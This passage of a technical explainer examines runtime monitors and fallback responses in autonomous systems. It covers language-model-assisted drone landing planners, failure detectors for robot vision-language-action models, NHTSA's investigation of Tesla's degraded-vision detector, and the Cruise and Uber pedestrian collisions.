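Here uⁱₖ is the command at step k on the way to fallback i, d is the number of fallbacks, and K is the longest delay allowed for the language model. After step K the paths may separate, and each must end at its own site within the planning horizon. Before any alarm, the fallback paths must also share their first command with the route to the destination, so the drone never takes a step that leaves it without a fallback. This extends Simplex's idea of a recoverable state to account for the time needed for a decision.

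Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its limits and reaches the site that the language model chooses. The proof requires an accurate model of the drone's motion, at least one reachable fallback at the start, sites where the drone can safely remain, and an answer from the language model within K steps. During normal flight, it guarantees only that at least one fallback stays available, although several did in the tests. It does not cover whether the chosen site is sensible.

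### Tests in simulation and on a drone

To test the planner, Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a hazard appeared at a random moment and the language model had up to 1.5 seconds to answer. A planner that looked for a path only after the answer reached the chosen site in 15% of flights. One that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay reached it in 23%, because it flew on while waiting and some sites dropped out of reach. AESOP reached the site in all 500 flights, as its design should ensure when the delay stays within the limit. The baseline results are more informative because they show how much a delay of 1.5 seconds can matter.

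In another test, a real drone had to land on a red box. Object detection and embedding together took about 0.05 seconds. The slow stage used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds on average over 500 trial queries. The time limit was 4.3 seconds, which 95% of the queries met. When another drone occupied the red box, the system diverted to a blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor triggered the fast stage, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

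No answer came late in these flights, but one query in twenty exceeds the limit, so late answers are certain in regular service. Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of a default fallback for that case to future work. The drone also flew no faster than 1 m/s, which gave it plenty of time.

In a separate test of detection on written scenes for an imaginary air taxi, the fast stage classified 93% of scenes correctly using an embedding model with only 110 million parameters. GPT-4 classified 75% correctly when it answered directly and 86% when it reasoned step by step. The small model did better because it could compare each scene with a record of what the aircraft normally handles. Its accuracy depended more on how many kinds of object the record contained than on how many scenes.

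The slow stage then had to separate dangerous anomalies, such as a fighter jet, from harmless ones, such as an aeroplane on a known flight path:

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies that led to a fallback | Harmless anomalies that led to a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |

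These models are old, and current ones would probably judge better. But the test scored only whether the model called for a fallback, and choosing the right fallback is harder.

### FORTRESS: preparing the slow reasoning in advance

AESOP depends on landing sites that engineers define beforehand, and its paths avoid obstacles but not semantic dangers. A drone could therefore fly past a burning building on its way to a safe roof. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system from the same Stanford group that addresses both problems. FORTRESS does its slow reasoning during normal operation, before any alarm.

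While the drone is flying normally, a model that processes images and text marks possible landing sites in the camera image, which takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists dangers to expect in the area, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", in 4 to 16 seconds. The system stores both results. After an alarm, it compares descriptions of the surroundings with the listed dangers and treats a place as unsafe if

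d(description, danger) < Δ

where d is the distance between the two embeddings. Engineers set the threshold Δ from descriptions of safe scenes, so that nearly all of them lie further away. In a test with a four-legged robot in a room under construction, "person" and "ladder" each counted as safe, but "person on a ladder" came too close to "Worker Injury".

This comparison took 0.011 seconds on the drone's computer, and planning a path around the unsafe places took 1.28 seconds on average. Ganai and colleagues call this real time. The drone in the landing-site example would travel 6.4 metres while waiting for the path, so the planner would still need to allow for a delay, though a much shorter one.

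In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. A planner based on AESOP flew into unsafe areas, such as a rooftop party. Another, based on Safe-Lang, kept 4 metres away from every object and often found no path. Ganai and colleagues had to adapt both methods for this comparison, because neither was built to find landing sites from images. FORTRESS also needs a separate monitor to trigger the fallback.

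### Invented and missed hazards

Both systems depend on a correct description of the scene. Sinha and colleagues tested this with simulated drives past misleading stop signs and traffic lights. Their best text-based detector averaged about 95% accuracy with hand-corrected descriptions, but only 70% with the object detector's own descriptions. The object detector often described real stop signs as pictures of stop signs, which is what a misleading billboard would show, and it missed some of the actual anomalies. The researchers attribute these errors to the simulator's artificial graphics, so real images may give better results, but they did not test this on real roads.

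A detector that skipped the text and embedded the images directly reached 90%, but it reacted to new scenery as well as to new meanings. As a result, on routes missing from its record, it raised false alarms on 57% of normal scenes, compared with 19% for the text-based detector.

Ganai and colleagues compared their stored list of dangers with language models that had to judge each scene on the spot:

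| Method | Vehicle scenes: hazards found | Vehicle scenes: safe scenes rejected | Robot in the room: hazards found | Robot in the room: safe scenes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, OpenAI embeddings | 83% | 2% | 51% | 18% |
| FORTRESS, Qwen2 embeddings | 65% | 10% | 82% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 77% | 89% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 15% | 100% | 30% |

GPT-4o flagged every hazard in the vehicle scenes but also flagged three quarters of the safe ones, so a car that acted on its warnings would rarely move. FORTRESS raised far fewer false alarms, but its results varied with the embedding model. OpenAI's did best on the vehicle scenes but missed half the hazards around the robot. The vehicle scenes were synthetic text, and the robot's data came from a single room.

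### Failure detectors for vision-language-action models

A growing number of robots are controlled by vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed at 80 to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of new ones. *SAFE* presents a monitor that tries to predict failure. An alarm at everything unusual would be useless, because these robots routinely face unfamiliar tasks.

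The method uses the numbers inside the robot's own network. When a robot dropped a pot or missed its grip, these numbers moved into the same region as in failed attempts at quite different tasks. A small additional network, trained on successful and failed attempts, turns them into a failure score in less than a millisecond. In simulation, it scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one about 78% of the time on new tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested it on a real robot arm with 13 tasks. In their examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped, which is useful for calling a human but too late to save the object.

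*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only alarms that come no later than the failure. Its detector, VLA-TuG, learns from the part of each failed attempt before things go wrong. The scores below are the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over all thresholds that cause false alarms in at most 40% of successful attempts. Random alarms would score roughly 20%.

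| What was new in the test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | Better version of SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 68% | 40% | 42% |
| The combination of skill and objects | 67% | 47% | 46% |
| The whole skill | 68% | 39% | 30% |
| The task, on a real robot | 48% | 26% | 25% |

VLA-TuG is clearly better only when the whole skill is new. On the real robot, neither detector did much better than chance on the new task.

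Podolinsky and colleagues also set their threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures, and their method gives no threshold if the data don't support both limits. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. The formal guarantee covers only familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of the remaining runs, depending on the limit, compared with at most 21% for older methods. Having no threshold is more useful than having a limit that does not hold, but these percentages each come from about ten runs or fewer.

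Even a guaranteed detector can produce mostly false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues give a lower bound for the share of alarms that are genuine:

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of attempts that fail, β the guaranteed share of failures caught and α the highest false-alarm rate. With β = 60% and α = 30%, the bound is 67% for a robot that fails half the time. For a robot that fails in 5% of attempts, it drops to 10%. As robots improve, the same monitor becomes more of a nuisance, so it needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

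Both detectors need recorded failures for training. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that such recordings are expensive, can be unsafe to collect, and may not include the failures that occur in new conditions. Its method slightly alters the robot's network and measures how much the resulting movements differ. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also works without failure data. It checks how far the network's internal values are from those produced by its training data and whether successive plans are inconsistent.

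### How far this covers unknown unknowns

A language model trained on internet text could plausibly serve as the fundamentally different model that Burton and McDermid require of a supervisor. For example, it can recognise that a burning roof is a bad landing site without anyone specifying this, even if the hazard was an unknown unknown to the drone's designers.

A language model can catch an unlisted hazard only if every earlier step preserves the relevant fact. If the object detector describes a chemical spill as "water on the floor", nothing in the text indicates a chemical hazard. A missing railing may not appear in the text, because object detectors list what is present. The fast stage can also let a hazard through when its description resembles a stored one, and then the language model never receives it. FORTRESS still relies on a list, although a language model writes it and the entries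 are broad. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the system as accepting a fallback that isn't close to a known failure state. A danger unlike anything on the list would therefore pass as safe.

The experiments cannot show how often this happens. Sinha and colleagues drew their anomalies from prepared lists and documented failures of driverless cars, so someone had already thought of every hazard. Good results on such tests show that the monitor can generalise beyond its own stored experience, which is valuable, but hazards that nobody has imagined may also be hard to describe.

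Shared errors weaken the argument further, as they did for the Collins monitor that needed the same camera as the network. AESOP's two stages use the same object detector, so one wrong label causes errors in both. A monitor inside a vision-language-action model is even less independent. If the robot's network mistakes a glass bowl for a plastic one, its internal numbers may look like those of a successful attempt. Such robots also use models pretrained on internet data, so even a separate language model may have learned some of the same mistakes. Evaluation can have this weakness too. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini to label when each failure began, then trained and scored their detector with those labels.

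Because the language model's judgement comes with no guarantee, it matters a great deal what the model is allowed to do. If it wrongly dismisses an alarm, the robot is about as exposed as it would be without this monitor, provided the verified collision checks keep running and the model cannot switch them off. Choosing the wrong fallback can be worse than taking no action, for example if a drone diverts from an empty roof to a field full of people.

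## Tesla's detector of degraded camera vision

Tesla cars on public roads already run a monitor for impaired camera vision. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla added a degradation detection system that is meant to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust impairs the cameras, and to warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether the detector does this in time, and has not yet decided whether it is defective.

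According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed the detector when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla installed it in existing and new cars through a software update.

### What is public about the monitor

The table applies the five-part monitor specification to the detector. Many entries are based on the questions NHTSA asks Tesla in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), so they are less certain than a description by Tesla would be.

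| Part | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The cameras see well enough for FSD to recognise objects and the road ahead | How much fog or glare is too much |
| Signal | Probably the camera images, since NHTSA asks about training examples of fog, glare and dust | The exact inputs, and how often the detector reads them |
| Threshold | Apparently a cut-off on a confidence value | The cut-off |
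| Response | An "FSD Degraded" alert, and apparently slowing down in some cases | Any deadline for the alert, and when FSD hands over control |
| Authority | The driver | How Tesla tested whether drivers notice the alert and react |

Tesla has tried to keep the details secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to protect the marked parts of its first reply "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later reply that has no public version. Outsiders therefore cannot check NHTSA's or Tesla's interpretation of the evidence.

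### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

The only known death in the investigation occurred at Rimrock, Arizona, where a 2021 Tesla Model Y struck a pedestrian. According to state police cited by KQED, a Californian broadcaster, this happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023. NHTSA gives the date as 28 November, which would fit a time recorded in UTC. Two other vehicles had already collided on Interstate 17 and were blocking the left lane, and a Toyota had stopped there.

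Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, under an order requiring carmakers to report such crashes. The next day it began developing an update to the detector. The timing suggests a connection, but Tesla's reasons are not public.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The figures below come from the opening summaries of the two investigations, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*.

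| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged problem | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The detector does not notice impaired vision and warn the driver appropriately |

The later investigation also covers newer model years, so the rise in the number of vehicles does not show that the problem has spread. More importantly, NHTSA first asked how FSD copes with poor visibility and now focuses on whether the monitor detects it. The agency also plans to analyse six recent incidents that may be related but are not among the nine.

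NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. It does not say how many crashes were of each kind. While reviewing Tesla's replies, the agency found more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings are about particular crashes. It is still only a concern that the detector is inadequate in general, both in its original form and after the update, and the July letter calls this an "alleged defect".

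Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean that the update would have prevented them, since a driver alerted earlier might still have reacted too late. By March 2026, almost 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, NHTSA did not know when the company had deployed it or which cars had it.

NHTSA sent Tesla its 24 questions on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the individual crashes, the alerts and needless braking. By early October, it appears that Tesla had not replied publicly or issued a recall over the issue, and that NHTSA had not closed the case. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash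 probe* (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

### Checking the cameras through the cameras

If the detector does use the camera images, it shares its only sensor with the system it monitors. It can still be useful, because dense fog or strong glare reduces contrast across the whole image, which software can detect from the image itself.

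Partial losses of vision are harder to detect. A dust cloud 100 metres ahead can hide a stopped car while the lane markings close to the bumper remain sharp. The camera image may then look much like one of an empty road. The dust can therefore cause FSD to plan for an empty road and also prevent a detector that relies on the same image from raising an alarm.

The crashes in which FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead fit this explanation, but nobody outside Tesla can confirm it without the images and logs. The difference between the two cases would matter to a designer. If FSD is tracking a car 60 metres ahead and the car disappears without leaving the lane, software can flag that as suspicious, but this check can't work if FSD never detected the car.

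A second type of sensor could help with both cases. If a radar receives an echo from a lane where the cameras detect nothing, one of the two must be wrong. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued against combining them. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Electrek quotes private messages in which he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time, which Electrek's editor disputes.

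Musk mainly objects to using radar for driving. Tesla could instead use radar only to check the cameras, without feeding its readings into the driving software. Radar errors would then cause unnecessary warnings, so Tesla would need to know how many of these warnings drivers would tolerate.

Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency thinks it may show what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the test records and correspondence behind it. Electrek suggests that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but the contents are not public and this is a guess from the title.

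Besides radar, a car can use the sun's position as independent evidence. It can calculate that position from the time, its location and its heading, and so predict glare before it reaches the cameras. Like He and Schumann's afternoon limit for taxiing aircraft, this method would cause some false alarms on overcast days, and it wouldn't help with dust.

### How early a warning has to come

Even a correct alert has to leave the driver enough time. Suppose FSD is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle that it has not detected. The driver notices nothing until the alert, takes an assumed 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes at 5 m/s²:

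distance covered while reacting = 30 × 1.5 = 45 m

braking distance = 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 m

The driver needs 135 metres, which the car covers in 4.5 seconds at its original speed. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is at the slow end of the range that Liu and colleagues cite for human drivers. Someone who has been watching FSD drive for an hour may take longer, so the table also includes an assumed time of 3 seconds.

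| Time from alert to impact if nobody brakes | Distance left | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 108 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 2 s | 60 m | 99 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | 76 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | 44 km/h | 88 km/h |
| 5 s | 150 m | No collision | 62 km/h |
| 6 s | 180 m | No collision | The car just stops in time |

An alert one second before impact would appear in the records as a successful detection, but the car would hit the obstacle at full speed. Even with harder braking, at 8 m/s², the faster driver would still need the alert about 3.4 seconds before impact. Swerving may take less time if the next lane is free.

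The detector should be able to warn the driver earlier than an ordinary collision warning can, because it doesn't have to detect the stopped vehicle. It can issue an alert as soon as the car enters the fog, perhaps half a minute before the car reaches any obstacle. An alert immediately before a crash could therefore mean that the detector was slow, or that visibility had dropped sharply only a moment earlier, as it might in a dust cloud. NHTSA's public summaries do not distinguish between these explanations.

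A warning also works only if the driver notices it. Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, so a driver now has to see it on the screen. Tesla has not published a reason, though drivers may have been ignoring an alert that sounded too often. Tesla instructs drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. In a 2025 e-mail to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, worried that a new function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. A drowsy driver may not react in time to a warning that leaves only a few seconds.

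In fog, even an attentive driver may not be able to see the stopped vehicle, so a warning helps mainly by getting the driver to slow down. The car could slow down by itself. If it braked gently at 2 m/s² from the start of a three-second alert, the driver with the 3-second reaction time would hit the obstacle at about 79 km/h instead of 108. But false alarms would make the car slow down for no reason, possibly with another car close behind.

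### What NHTSA wants to know about the detector

The July letter is unusually detailed about the time budget. For conditions in which FSD hands control to the driver, NHTSA asks how long it takes:

1. from the moment the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it;
2. from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
3. from first detection until the driver receives an alert;
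4. from the alert until the system disengages.

The first figure would help show whether the detector was slow or visibility dropped suddenly. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers before it disengages, and which conditions the detector cannot recognise at all.

For two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA also requests the thresholds, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the training and test data. Both error counts are needed to judge the detector, because a change that reduces false alarms can also increase missed detections. NHTSA asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether detection got worse as a result.

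These numbers would not show how often the detector fails when FSD does too. A detector might recognise 95% of foggy images and fail mainly on those in which FSD has also missed a vehicle, where an alert matters most. Guérin and colleagues similarly argued that detecting unusual images is different from detecting wrong answers. Tesla would have to count how often the detector gave no alert when FSD had missed something, and NHTSA does not ask for that figure directly.

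NHTSA also wants to know from how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. If fog reduced the detection distance to 50 metres, a car braking at 5 m/s² could stop in time only from about 80 km/h or less, even if it reacted instantly. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA asks for the test results and a list of the cars that use it. Success against glare would not show that the cameras work in fog or dust, which can block the light from an object before it reaches the camera.

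The remaining questions concern the driver's role in the safety system. NHTSA asks for studies of reaction times, including how Tesla recruited the participants, and for any research behind the yellow alert. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, among them "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. Drivers who believe such a claim have less reason to take over when the monitor's warning appears.

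### What nine crashes cannot establish

The nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails, because when it recognises fog early and the driver slows down, there is usually no crash to count. Nine failures in 900 dangerous situations would be a failure rate of 1%, and nine in 900,000 would be 0.001%. Nobody outside Tesla knows which rate is closer to the truth, and Tesla may not know either.

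An estimated 3,203,754 Teslas have had FSD activated at least once, but that number does not measure how much FSD is used. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help. However, it has not asked how many of those miles were driven in fog, dust or glare, and a crash rate for all weather could hide a serious problem in these rare conditions.

The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. The agency does not accuse Tesla of hiding crashes in this investigation. Owners' complaints do not reveal any further crashes, since NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory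 reports or the media, and of the other two from Tesla.

NHTSA has changed its definition of a relevant crash. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) covered crashes in which FSD had been active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The July 2026 letter reduces this to 15 seconds. If a driver took over from FSD in fog and crashed 20 seconds later, only the first definition would include the crash.

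A crash in poor visibility with FSD engaged also does not prove that the detector caused it. An attentive human driver might have hit the same vehicle in the same dust, and NHTSA has not published a comparison with human drivers in similar conditions.

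## When the response is wrong: the Cruise collision of 2023 and the Uber collision of 2018

A fallback can cause harm even when the alarm that triggers it is correct. On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car detected the collision and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her along underneath. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian but, by design, held back emergency braking for one second.

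### The collision in San Francisco

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for Cruise. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent relied on data from Cruise but also inspected the car and examined the recordings frame by frame.

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light, then both crossed Market Street when it turned green. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit her.

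| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 28 km/h |
| −1.17 s | She separates from the Nissan | 29 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 s | It stops for less than 0.1 s | 0 km/h |
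| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | – |
| 3.8 s | Its traction control reacts to the resistance of her body | – |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop | – |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest | 0 km/h |

The software had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian and throw her into it.

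Exponent lists this as a contributing factor, but doubts that the robotaxi could have avoided her. It would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too. The robotaxi reacted half a second after she landed. Braking sooner within that half second might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

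The car's behaviour after the impact was easier to avoid. Cruise's software estimated the severity of a collision from several factors, including the type of object and which side of the car it hit. The software determined the side from the object's tracked position just before the impact. By then, the lidars used for this could detect little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

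A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software classified the collision as a side impact and selected a milder response, which was to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car drove on for about 6 metres (20 feet) with the pedestrian underneath and reached 12 km/h (7.7 mph).

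The software finally stopped the car because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and once the difference had built up, the software treated it as a malfunction. This check did not depend on detecting a person. Like Rushby's proposed check on fuel levels, it responded to a consequence without anyone having foreseen the cause, but it took four seconds from when the car started moving again.

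There were earlier signs of a problem. The traction control reacted two seconds before the wheel-speed check, and a side camera had the pedestrian's lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### The assumption behind pulling over

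The pull-over was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a state in which it can remain with as little danger as possible after something has gone wrong. Which state that is depends partly on what the car can still do. Cruise ranked malfunctions accordingly:

| Degraded state | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full; the fault is harmless | Keep working until the end of the shift |
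| 2 | Full, but a safety system has a tolerable fault | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Backup driving functions only | Slow down gradually and stop away from intersections and other high-risk areas |
| 5 | Primary driving functions lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

The ranking makes sense for a faulty car on an ordinary road. Other vehicles may hit a car that stops in a traffic lane, so it should leave the lane if it still can. But this assumes that the path ahead and the space under the car are clear. In San Francisco, that assumption was false, although Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. A robotaxi that could no longer drive would have stayed where it first stopped and hurt the pedestrian less.

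The software also needed much stronger evidence for moving than it had. If p is the probability that someone is under or directly in front of the car, moving is the better choice only if

p × harm from driving over or dragging a person < harm from staying in the lane

If dragging someone is 200 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives, the car should move only if p is below 0.5%. A few incomplete lidar measurements of one leg cannot justify that much confidence. It would be safer to keep the car still after any collision with a person or an unidentified object until there is good evidence that nobody is in the way. But the car would then also block traffic, possibly including an ambulance, whenever the software mistook a pothole for a collision.

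### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise reported a recall of 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. According to *Cruise Llc*, a copy of the recall record, the collision detection software could make a car wrongly try to pull over after a crash. Cruise updated its supervised test cars over the air and committed to repairing its driverless cars before they returned to service. In its statement on the findings, Cruise says the update fixed the underlying issues but does not describe the new rule for when a car should stay put or move after a crash.

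By then, the company had lost its permission to operate driverless cars in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits on 24 October. The department said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met with officials that day.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but had not pointed the dragging out. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The firm did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them, though it interviewed only Cruise's employees and contractors. A regulator's control loop depends on such reports, and here the most important information, that the dragging had occurred, did not reliably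 reach the officials who had to act on it.

Information also moved slowly within the company. According to interview notes, two remote assistance contractors said that the car moved after the impact and that one could "see and hear bumps". Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to the contractors until weeks later. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote staff saw.

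Cruise paused all its driving operations. Its chief executive left, and nine other people left in December, including leaders from its safety and legal teams. Koopman (2024) adds that the company cut its workforce by 24%. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

### The collision in Tempe

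In the 2018 Uber crash, the car failed to brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A modified Volvo was driving itself at about 72 km/h (45 mph), with a human operator supervising, as Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph), and she died at the scene.

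The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then changed its classification repeatedly:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
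| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It then either treated Herzberg as stationary or assigned her the usual movement of a vehicle or bicycle, so it did not predict that she would cross.

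At an assumed walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved 70 centimetres sideways in half a second, so a few consecutive positions would have shown that she was crossing, however the software classified her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking at only 2.7 m/s².

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The claim is plausible, but the developers already knew the case they were testing.

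### A second without emergency braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took control. Uber used this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

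After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, it sounded the alert and began slowing the car 0.2 seconds before impact.

The speeds recorded by the car put it about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and it covered about 19 of those metres during the delay. The following estimates show what braking immediately could have achieved:

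| Braking from 1.2 s before the impact | Speed at the same point |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 63 km/h |
| Increasing by 5 m/s³, up to 7 m/s² | About 50 to 56 km/h |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 28 km/h |
| 9 m/s² at once, about what police calculated the car could achieve | The car stops just short |

Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the last two rows are best cases. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped only modestly, because the limit on how fast braking could increase would have used up most of the remaining time. Uber needed to change both settings or detect the danger earlier.

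Auto GCAS also gives the pilot time to react, but then it pulls the aircraft up by itself. Uber's software waited for the operator to act and had no equally forceful response if she did nothing. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake up to its limit even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### Protection that existed only on paper

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these were off whenever Uber's system was driving, which left the operator as the only backup. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

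The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also linked her behaviour to automation complacency, a tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had made this complacency more dangerous by reducing the operators in each car from two to one.

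| Layer | What it relied on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Path prediction | A stable classification | The classification kept changing, and each change erased the history |
| Uber's emergency response | An operator ready to intervene | She was looking down and received no alert when the delay began |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Being switched on | It was off during automated driving |
| The operator | Constant attention, with no second operator to help | She was watching a show |
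| Uber's supervision of operators | Someone reviewing the camera recordings | Uber rarely reviewed them |
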